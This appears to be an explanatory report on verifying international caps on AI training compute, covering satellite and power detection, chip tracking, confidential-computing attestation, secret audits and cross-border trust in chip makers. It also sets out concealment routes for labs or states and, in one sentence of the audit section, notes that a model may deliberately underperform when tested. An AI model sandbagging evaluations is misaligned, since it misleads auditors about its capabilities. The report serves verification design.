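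Epoch AI used the seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two fans, to estimate that it had 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. It adjusted its model using its reference sites, so the closest matches may overstate the model's accuracy. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. The analysts once mistook one kind of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1,500 MW for a building that could not have used so much.

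By this method, the largest AI data centre in November 2026 was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, at about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 had about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average, though the data centres may have drawn less than their capacity. The method also works in China, but the estimates there are less stable. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered the estimate for Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia from 184 to 170 MW, and from 89,000 to 81,000 H100 equivalents. The revised estimate is about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

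Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78 per cent. The project concentrates on large, recent sites, so the rest is not necessarily hidden. An intelligence agency with its own satellites would presumably find more of it.

### How small a site can escape notice

Outside observation works best on large sites, which are also the hardest to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, looked for the size at which each detection method fails. A site with 10,000 H100 equivalents draws about 10 MW and usually needs cooling towers or chillers that look too large for its 2,000-square-metre building. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In the one open test that Koopmanschap and Barten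 rely on, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all those below it, but only four were that small.

Whether this is good enough depends on the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with a strict limit on training compute: one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and runs at 40 per cent of capacity, as in the earlier examples, a single hidden site would reach these limits in roughly the following times.

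| Cap on training | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

Satellites could be very useful for enforcing the highest cap, because a site small enough to go unnoticed would need about eight years to exceed it. They would be of little use for enforcing the lowest cap, which a site with 1,000 chips could exceed within a month.

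All this assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. A site of that size could exceed even the highest cap within a year. They admit that concealment is the least studied part of their analysis.

One form of concealment has now had a detailed study. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, imagined 100,000 H100 equivalents on the seabed, drawing 150 to 200 MW. The heat would warm the passing water by

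temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × speed of current × width of site × depth of mixing).

A current of 0.17 metres a second is enough to keep the rise in water temperature from a 200 MW site to 0.3°C, which is within natural variation, if the site is 100 metres wide and the heat mixes to a depth of 10 metres. Coastal currents are usually faster than that. In a calm lake, 150 MW would warm the water by 0.7 to 2.4°C, so a cheat would have to avoid lakes and sheltered inlets. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only within 5 to 20 kilometres, so they would generally have to be inside the host's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms also make a similar noise.

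Building such a site would be much harder to hide than running it. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the necessary power cables, and they carry transponders. Repairs would also be a problem. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would do better with an old mine or an ordinary-looking factory, where technicians can walk in. They add that monitoring would miss a cable laid before it began, which is a reason for states to start monitoring before they have an agreement.

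### Electricity records

A data centre's electricity use is high and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use less at night. An analyst can estimate how many operations a site performed from the energy it consumed and the efficiency of its chips. The accuracy of the estimate is limited by the guess about the chips. Wasil and colleagues call the method plausible in theory but unproven in practice.

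Smaller sites are hard to distinguish from other heavy users of electricity. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and cold stores also run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten report that officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A state could also bypass the grid. Scher and Thiergart mention naval reactors, each of which can produce tens of megawatts or more. Electricity records are more useful for confirming that a known site is idle than for finding an unknown one.

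### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart conclude that states should concentrate on tracking chips and treat the search for secret data centres as a supplement. When they wrote, over 80 per cent of data centre electricity went to work other than AI, so a search for buildings would produce many false leads, some of them at sensitive government sites. Advanced chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of them, three firms supply their high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used to produce them. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an inspector could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and number of machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips will not be feasible for some years.

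The chips already sold are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Those companies could still keep chips in unknown places. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and the rest to smaller companies or to nobody. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million. That is about 5 per cent of the total, but enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. The estimate is very rough. Elsewhere they say that anywhere from hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. It includes chips that small firms bought openly as well as chips that were diverted illegally, so it doesn't measure smuggling.

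If customs records show that a region imports many more AI chips than its declared data centres need, somebody may be building an undeclared one. But these records don't include chips made domestically, such as the 104,700 Huawei Ascend 910C chips that the November revision of Epoch AI's updates put at Horinger. Banks could also report large purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering, although a buyer could hide its purchases by using several shell companies.

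Manufacturers, shippers, banks and customs offices hold these records, so a lab's secrecy does little to keep them from a verifier. The obstacle is the suppliers' confidentiality, which governments can override by law without seeing any of a lab's code. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of chips, their owners and their locations as highly feasible within a year. They would support it with inspections of a random sample of the declared chips, and perhaps with cameras to check that the chips aren't moved.

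### Chips that report where they are

A chip could also help to verify its own location. It would hold a private key, a secret number with which it signs messages. A server at a known location would send the chip a challenge, which the chip would sign and return. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area. Delays make the chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer, because no signal travels faster than light. This method shows roughly which region a chip is in but not which building, which may suit a lab that wants to protect its sites.

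The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracts it can answer from another machine while the chip is somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think that existing chips, including the H100, are probably not secure enough against the most capable states, and that better ones would take at least two years. A tamper-proof unit attached to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit, but states could fit it only to chips they can find. Location reports can therefore help keep track of declared chips, but states would still need sales records and intelligence to find the missing ones.

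### Where outside observation stops

An outsider can find a large data centre and estimate its capacity but cannot tell whether it is training a model or serving customers. Epoch AI often does not know which company is using a site, or how much of it, because cloud providers keep their contracts with AI labs secret.

An outsider also cannot tell a run just below a cap from one just above it. Suppose an observer estimates that a site could perform 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If the estimate may be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁷, with about a one-in-five chance that it lies outside that range. The observer cannot tell whether the site could have broken a cap of 10²⁷, let alone whether it did. To find out, a verifier has to account for the work done inside the building, and lab secrecy begins to matter at that point.

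### Why a compute limit becomes harder to check

Even a perfect count of chips is a weaker guide each year to what a lab can do with them. One reason is distributed training, which spreads a single run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres. Each would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW, below the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable. They think a government bent on cheating would accept a cost penalty of, say, 30 per cent. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centres, though over its own fast network. How well the technique would work over ordinary links, with thousands of chips at each site, was still uncertain when they wrote.

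Algorithms are also improving. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three every year, so that a model which took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. They put the improvement in computing per watt at 1.6 times a year. Together, these rates would cut the electricity needed for a given capability by a factor of 4.8 a year:

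3 × 1.6 = 4.8, and 4.8^1.5 ≈ 10.5.

At these rates, a training run that needs a conspicuous 100 MW site today would fit into a 10 MW site in about eighteen months. These are rough estimates from 2024, but even half that pace would matter for an agreement meant to last a decade.

How serious this is depends on the agreement's purpose. Better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so the leading models will probably still come from the largest sites, which are becoming more conspicuous. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. An agreement that only restrains the leaders can concentrate on the largest sites. But if states want to prevent anyone from gaining a particular dangerous capability, they must keep lowering the cap, and each reduction brings it closer to the size at which hidden sites go undetected.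 Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known ones.

Labs can also improve a model after its main training run, or get better answers from it by letting it reason for longer. Producing a token takes roughly 2 FLOP per weight, so a model with a trillion weights uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning. A million such answers take 2 × 10²³ FLOP, none of which counts towards a cap on training, and from outside this looks like heavy customer use. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list adds a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on later training, but satellites could not help to enforce a cap that low.

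### A rule against hiding

The United States and the Soviet Union also had to protect a system of checks that depended on observation from outside. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the first SALT agreement, both signed in May 1972, relied on national technical means. In Article XII of the treaty and Article V of SALT, each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of observation, provided the other used them in line with international law, and not to deliberately conceal anything in a way that impeded verification. The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing practices for construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could continue to do so.

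Wasil and colleagues suggest similar commitments for AI, modelled on the later START treaties. A ban on interference would cover blinding or jamming satellites and faking replies from chips that report their location. A ban on concealment would cover disguising a data centre as a factory, burying it, or piping its heat out to sea to hide it from thermal cameras. Labs could still hide and guard their weights, methods and data as much as they liked.

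It is hard to prove that concealment is deliberate. The Chinese company Highlander already runs commercial data centres on the seabed off Hainan, where cold water makes cooling cheap, as Teague and colleagues describe. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, according to Epoch AI. An exemption for existing practice, like the one in 1972, would permit both designs, and a state that wanted to cheat could copy them. Negotiators could close this gap by making states declare every AI site that exceeds a set power level and whose cooling is not visible from above. They could also require local authorities to publish permits for backup generators, as many American authorities already do.

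If an agreement required states to declare their AI chip sites, hiding one would itself be a breach. A verifier who found an undeclared site in a disused mine would not have to prove what the chips there had been computing, which nobody can establish from outside.

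## Can a chip prove what it ran without revealing the model?

An outside observer can estimate how much computing a data centre could have done, but the evidence of what it did is inside the building. The chips could provide that evidence by signing reports of the software they ran. Much of the technology already exists, because companies that rent space on other people's computers want proof that nobody is reading their data. This technology, known as confidential computing, relies on the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a chip that should stop even the machine's operator from reading or changing what is inside.

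### How a protected area works

A cloud company such as Amazon divides each of its computers into several virtual machines and rents them to different customers. The program that does this, called the hypervisor, manages every virtual machine's memory and can therefore read it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes two hardware features that prevent this. The first is isolation, in which the chip blocks other programs from accessing part of its memory. The second is encryption, which is needed because most of a computer's memory is on separate chips. The processor scrambles data before sending it there and unscrambles it on return, using a key that it generates at start-up and keeps where no software can read it. The hypervisor still allocates memory and disk space, and it can observe when a program uses its memory and which parts it uses,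 but the data it can read is scrambled.

These features keep a secret, but they don't show anyone outside what is running. For that, the chip needs attestation, which works in four steps:

1. *The chip measures the software.* A computer starts in stages. A small program fixed in the chip loads the firmware, which loads a further program, and so on up to the operating system and the application. At each stage the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file. It combines the hashes in a register that software cannot overwrite: new value = hash(old value, hash of next stage). The final value depends on every stage and on their order.
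2. *The verifier sends a fresh random number.* The chip must include this number in its report. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, this prevents the operator from replaying an old report, perhaps one saved from a day when the machine ran honest software.
3. *The chip signs the report.* The manufacturer has built a different secret key into each chip. The chip uses it to certify a second key, which signs the measurement, the random number and the firmware's version.
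4. *The verifier checks the report.* The signature must lead back to the manufacturer through a chain of certificates, the random number must be the one she sent, and the measurement must match the software she expects. Only then does anyone send secrets to the machine.

Early TEEs protected a single application and had very little memory. Newer ones from Intel and AMD protect a whole virtual machine, so developers can move large programs into them without rewriting them. A lab could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which relies only on mathematics, to show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing anything else. But Gloria Z reports that this slows a model down by several orders of magnitude. Attestation is much faster because it relies on the chip, but a rival state would have to decide whether to trust that chip.

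### From one processor to thousands of GPUs

Labs train models mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100. A processor's protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), does not automatically include the GPUs attached to it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes Nvidia's confidential mode, in which the GPU works with a processor that has its own TEE. The GPU first checks that Nvidia signed its firmware. It then agrees on an encryption key with the processor and produces its own signed report. Programs can run on the GPU only after that report passes the verifier's checks, and all data sent between the two chips is encrypted.

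With each generation of Nvidia hardware, one protected area can cover more. The H100 works alone or in a group of eight, but the GPUs in a group exchange data unencrypted, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) adds that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the traffic among up to eight GPUs. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into one protected area, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system is already in production.

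A frontier training run needs far more than 72 GPUs. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would contain 12,500 groups of eight, or about 1,400 Vera Rubin systems. Each group or system would produce its own report, and the verifier would also have to confirm that they were all working on the same declared job. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how developers made a model, left this kind of coordination to future work.

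The protection also slows the work. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs on eight GPUs with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode slowed serving a model to users by 1 to 3 per cent with well-tuned software, but by 30 to 40 per cent with some standard software. When training a model with 41 billion weights, each step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, a slowdown of 13 per cent, which rose to 24 per cent with a less precise number format. At 13 per cent, a ninety-day run would take about twelve days longer. A lab in a close race would notice the delay, but it is small compared with what states might gain from a verifiable agreement.

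Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have a commercial interest in a low figure, as does Nvidia. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance, while its own results for a model with 397 billion weights show losses of 1 to 7.5 per cent.

These tests also leave out traffic between machines, the most important part of a frontier run. Asad and Grunseid found that the whole training slowdown came from encrypting traffic between GPUs, but they measured only traffic inside one machine. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly through the network card. Confidential mode on the system they tested blocks that route, so the data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Nobody can tell from these results how much this would slow a run on thousands of machines. A new hardware standard should restore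 the direct route, but the system they tested did not yet support it.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) suggests a workaround for older GPUs that have no protected area. A protected processor keeps the model and hands the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU, then repeats a random sample of them to check the answers. The method is meant to prove that a model was trained in a way that protects personal data, but the same principle could apply to an inspection.

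### A declared training run, step by step

Suppose an agreement caps training at 10²⁷ FLOP and a lab wants to train the trillion-weight model from the earlier example, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁶. The illustrative procedure below combines the hashed declarations that Gloria Z describes with the signed records of computing that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes.

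Before the run, the lab and the verifier agree on a monitoring program that both have read. The program will start the lab's training code, count the operations and keep a log. The lab then sends the verifier hashes of its training code, settings and data. A hash doesn't disclose the file, but it commits the lab to it, because the hash would no longer match if the lab later swapped the file. If a file is short or predictable, a rival might be able to guess its contents. For example, a rival who suspected that the settings file was one of a thousand versions could hash them all and look for a match. The lab can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

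On the first day, every machine sends a signed report. Once the lab and the verifier have checked the reports, the lab releases the keys that decrypt its code and data inside the protected areas. During the run, the monitoring program hashes the weights at regular intervals and logs the number of operations so far. Each log entry contains the hash of the previous one, so the lab cannot remove or change an entry without breaking the chain. At the end, the program produces a signed certificate that records the hash of the final weights and whether the run stayed within the cap.

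| | What the rival receives | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | A hash | The lab's methods |
| Training data | A hash | Its content and amount |
| Weights | A hash of each saved version | The weights and how many there are |
| Computing used | "Below the cap" | The exact total |
| Machines | Their number, type and firmware | How the lab divided the work among them |
| Timing | When the run began and ended | How well the model turned out |

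It would be easy to reveal more than this by accident. If the certificate gave both the total computing and the number of tokens, the rival could use the rule of thumb for training compute to find the size of the model:

1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 2 × 10¹³) = 10¹² weights.

Giving only a verdict is therefore safer than giving a count, but the rival can still roughly estimate the total from the number of machines and the length of the run. A series of certificates would also show how often the lab trains, which is the kind of inference Daley worries about.

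After training, the hash of the finished weights can be used to check which model the lab deploys. The machine that loads the model can report the hash of its weights, and if the two hashes match, the deployed model is the one the lab declared. Any further training changes the hash, so a lab that updates its model every month would need a new certificate each time.

Baker and colleagues think security features in the chip could eventually leave a smaller margin of error than any other way of checking a lab's claims. But they say a problem central to this procedure is still unsolved. Even if both sides trust the system software, a verifier needs a reliable way to tell which code is running and where the model and data are in memory when the lab is trying to disguise them.

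### Why privacy depends on proof of the software

A user who wants proof that a chatbot company cannot read her messages needs to know exactly which program is running. As Gloria Z puts it, "you can't have privacy without integrity". Encrypted memory is not enough, because the program in the protected area has to decrypt her messages to answer them. If the company could alter that program, it could make it save a copy of everything she wrote, even while the encryption worked perfectly.

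A verifier checks the same signature and hash as the user, but for a different reason. The user wants a program that keeps no copies, while the verifier wants one that counts operations correctly. Software that is harder for a thief to alter is also harder for a cheating lab to alter, so in this respect better security directly improves verification.

The comparison with cloud computing is only partly accurate. A cloud customer protects its data from the machine's owner, but a lab may own both the data and the machine. Such a lab could keep its weights from a rival by keeping the rival out of the building. A protected area would instead help the lab make its claims believable. But the lab also has unlimited access to the chips that are supposed to verify those claims, so the rival has an obvious reason to doubt the chips.

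### Companies that already sell private AI

Apple, WhatsApp, Google and a smaller company, Tinfoil, have built AI services on this principle, and Gloria Z examines their published designs. The app on the user's device checks a signed report from the server before opening an encrypted channel to the protected area. The companies also publish records of their approved software or let outsiders audit the source code, because a hash is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the software does.

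An auditor could ask for the same reports from every server without seeing any user's messages. The agreement could also require the software to pass each request through a safety filter and log how much computing it used. Gloria Z hopes verification can become a checklist on top of systems companies have already built for profit. Nvidia's confidential computing customers include Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, according to Tech Edition, so the hardware is spreading without a treaty.

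Google's cloud rents out confidential virtual machines, but businesses that use its Gemini models through its Vertex AI service still cannot get a signed report of what produced the answers, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Amazon's model service, Bedrock, does not provide one either.

The commercial demand is also mostly for private *inference* (running a finished model to answer users), whereas a cap would cover training. A lab that trains its own model on its own chips has no customer to reassure, so it has much less commercial reason to attest its training. Gloria Z also points out that a company gains little from protecting its service against the most determined attackers. Its likely opponent is a dishonest operator seeking a commercial advantage, while verification of an agreement would have to withstand a state that may have access to the data centre before checks begin. Commercial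 demand can therefore pay for much of the engineering, but the strongest protections would probably need public money or a legal requirement.

### A prototype for secret tests on secret models

When an agreement requires tests on models, the lab wants to hide the weights from the auditor, and the auditor wants to hide the test questions from the lab, which could otherwise prepare the model for them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype, built at the University of Cambridge, in which both parties encrypt their secrets and send them to a protected area that neither can look into.

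An optional first stage shrinks the model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits into the limited memory. The protected area signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version, so the lab cannot substitute a safer model. For the audit, the protected area runs the tests and produces one overall score, which it publishes in a public log with a signature that ties it to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When a customer uses the model, the protected area checks that the weights match the audited ones and returns each answer with a signed link to the score. This gives the customer evidence that the lab deployed the same model it tested.

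Schnabl and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, which they reduced to 4 bits per weight. It ran on four processor cores in Amazon's version of a TEE, which could not use a GPU. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and replies to toxic messages. For comparison, they also ran the 4-bit version on an ordinary processor and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

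| | Protected processor | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The protected and ordinary processors scored about the same, which suggests that the protection did not distort the tests. The GPU scored better on the knowledge test because it used more precise weights and a longer context, the amount of text the model can consider at once. Protection made the processor 2.2 times as expensive to use. Schnabl and colleagues' figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for the ordinary processor. The protected one cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and was about 110 times slower.

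These figures would rule the method out for a large model, but most of the cost comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on protected GPUs to cost about five times as much as ordinary GPU inference, and Asad and Grunseid's later tests suggest that the protection itself may now add only a few per cent. Size is still a serious obstacle, because a model with a trillion weights is 125 times larger than the prototype's and would have to be spread over many GPUs.

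Publishing a single score also limits how much a hostile auditor could steal. Suppose the test code could read the weights and hide information in the score. A score out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it can carry about 9 bits, far too few to steal a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, which take up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. But 9 bits could still answer about nine yes-or-no questions about the model's design, so a lab would want to limit the number of audits and have someone it trusts read the test code.

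The signature also doesn't show whether the test was good. A model may deliberately perform badly when tested, and the protected area would then sign a genuine score that understates what the model can do.

### Checking that the software obeys the rules

A hash identifies software but doesn't show whether it does what the agreement requires. If the monitoring program counts operations wrongly, every machine will produce a valid report that it is running that faulty program. Someone therefore has to read the source code and confirm that the software on the machine was built from it. The best way to confirm the match is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. Gloria Z says that few software projects achieve this, and that it will be especially hard for AI software, which is complex and often secret.

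The measurement may also omit settings that affect the program. The security firm Trail of Bits gave these particular attention when it audited WhatsApp's design. One such setting could make a training program count only half its operations while its hash still passed every check. The measurement also describes the machine at start-up, so an attacker who later finds a flaw in the operating system may be able to replace files without changing it. Tinfoil includes its configuration file in the measurement and has the first program that runs enforce it, which protects against unmeasured settings better than against files being replaced later.

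Secrecy about training methods is a real obstacle to verification because those methods are part of the software the verifier has to judge. Weights and data are only numbers that the software processes, so a verifier can usually judge the software without seeing them. The lab could run its secret code inside a restricted area, with a public monitoring program around it, but the verifier would then have to trust the monitor to measure code that she cannot read. Gloria Z leaves open whether labs can keep their proprietary software private without making the system impossible to audit. A lab that lets a trusted third party read its training code could therefore offer much stronger proof than one that does not.

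### Work that no report mentions

Even a perfect report covers only the virtual machine that produced it. The hypervisor could start a second virtual machine on the same hardware and run a different model there without monitoring. The monitoring program in the first machine could not detect this undeclared work, because the isolation that protects the lab's declared work from intruders also separates the two machines.

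Gloria Z gives an example with a data centre of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. If the declared work accounts for 99 per cent of the computing, the other 1 per cent is equivalent to 100 GPUs:

100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ FLOP a second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

Gloria Z rounds this to 100 days. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is the strict threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose fellowship supported the work. The calculation assumes the hidden GPUs run at full capacity. At the 40 per cent used in earlier examples, they would take about nine and a half months.

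As with satellites, how much this matters depends on the cap. The table below shows what share of a data centre a cheat would have to hide to reach each cap within a year, again assuming the same speed at 40 per cent of capacity.

| Cap on training | 10,000 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Impossible: the whole site would need 8 years | 79% |

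A verifier could enforce the highest cap despite large gaps in what the lab reports. Enforcing the lowest would require accounting for more than 99.9 per cent of the computing at a large site, which nobody has shown how to do.

The verifier could narrow the gap by requiring a report from every GPU known to them. In the Nvidia modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, each GPU belongs to one virtual machine at a time, so a cheat could not secretly split a GPU between declared and secret work at the same moment. The cheat could still use GPUs between declared jobs, and one per cent of a day is about 14 minutes. Attestation is typically a single check at start-up, according to NVIDIA. Requesting new reports at random times would make cheating riskier but would not show what the GPUs did between reports. The cheat could also overstate how much computing a declared job took and use the difference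 for something else.

A verifier could measure how hard each GPU is working, but Nvidia disables the built-in counters for this in confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the program is doing. Protecting the lab's secrets here removes evidence that the verifier could use. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a substitute, in which the verifier gives a GPU timed tasks that it should finish late if it is busy with other work. Power meters and network monitors outside the chip could provide further evidence without relying on the GPU's own measurements.

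## Would a rival state trust the chip's report?

A foreign inspector has to decide whether to believe a certificate that the lab's own machines produced for a declared training run. Engineers designed confidential computing to guard against a dishonest cloud operator. Such an operator did not make the chips, and it uses cameras and locked cages to keep most of its own staff away from them.

Under a treaty, the party suspected of cheating is the one that holds the chips. A government that wants to cheat can give its best engineers months alone with the chips, and it may have influence over the company that made them. Gloria Z thinks secret backdoors and collusion by chip makers are not so far-fetched when national security is at stake. Petrie and Aarne (2025) noted in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that Nvidia did not claim its confidential mode could withstand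 sophisticated physical tampering. Researchers with physical access have defeated commercial versions of this kind of protection.

Chip makers have had little reason to improve security, because most buyers cannot judge how secure a chip is and so cannot reward the companies that try. Security experts told Baker and colleagues that chip makers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and are very hard to persuade to give up speed for security.

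### Leak-proof for the owner, honest for the inspector

A device that both sides rely on has to meet two demands. The owner of the data centre must be sure that it leaks nothing and that nobody can use it to sabotage the chips. The inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged it to sign false reports. Who made the chip largely determines which demand is harder to meet. For the United States and China, the likely cases are these:

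| Chips | Lab | What the owner fears | What the inspector fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | Little from the maker | The maker helped the lab falsify reports |
| American | Chinese | A hidden function that leaks secrets or shuts the chip down | The lab altered the chip after delivery |
| Chinese | Chinese | Little from the maker | The maker helped the lab falsify reports |

The owner can do a lot to protect itself without trusting the device. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping it off the internet and physically limiting how much data can leave it. This makes it hard for the device to leak secrets and for the rival to disable thousands of devices at once with a signal. An inspector can't rely on isolation in the same way. Even a perfectly isolated device can sign a false report, so she has to know what is inside it.

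A rival state may still distrust the chip's report after reading the chip's published design. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), cites suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Publishing both standards did not prevent these suspicions. Aarne and Petrie think a hidden weakness would be even harder to spot in a chip's physical defences, where the science is less mature than in encryption.

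### Nvidia's dispute with Beijing

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip the company sold in China (Fortune, 2025). The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to include tracking. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely (TRT World, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*). Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (CTV News).

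The allegation may have been partly a bargaining move, since the United States had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier. But it shows that a country can see a verification feature in the chips it uses as a threat. The regulator treated location reporting in an American chip as a security risk, even though the same function would help an inspector.

China has since relied more on its own chips, though security is only one possible reason. In January 2026 it restricted imports of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, to special cases such as university research. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reported that experts attributed this variously to industrial policy, security and trade bargaining. By May, Chinese customs had barred another Nvidia chip and Huawei was on course for the largest share of China's AI chip market, according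 to *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*, by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing the Financial Times. Morgan Stanley expected Chinese companies to supply 86 per cent of that market by 2030. In July an Nvidia spokesperson said that China already had "millions of domestic chips", according to The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026). Nvidia was answering questions about its partners' sales to military-linked buyers, so it had an interest in playing down China's need for its products.

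China still uses American chips. The Wire China found that some military-linked institutions still named Nvidia chips in their tenders. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that smuggled Nvidia chips provided 22 per cent of China's AI computing and rented overseas data centres another 24 per cent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. New American restrictions in November may push more Chinese companies towards Huawei. An agreement would therefore have to cover both countries' chips, and American inspectors would increasingly receive reports signed by a Chinese manufacturer's hardware.

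### Who controls the signing keys

A chip's signature is only as trustworthy as the master key the manufacturer uses to certify its chips. Anyone who controls the master key could certify a key of their own and use it to sign a report for any software, without having the chip. The report would pass all the verifier's checks. Gloria Z calls this the hardest part of the technology to accept.

The main master keys belong to AMD, Intel and Nvidia, which are all American. A Chinese verifier checking an American lab would have to believe that the US government had not ordered or persuaded any of them to certify a false key, or hacked them to get one certified. An American verifier would have the same problem with Huawei. Buying from a friendlier supplier does not help, because the verifier does not choose the lab's chips.

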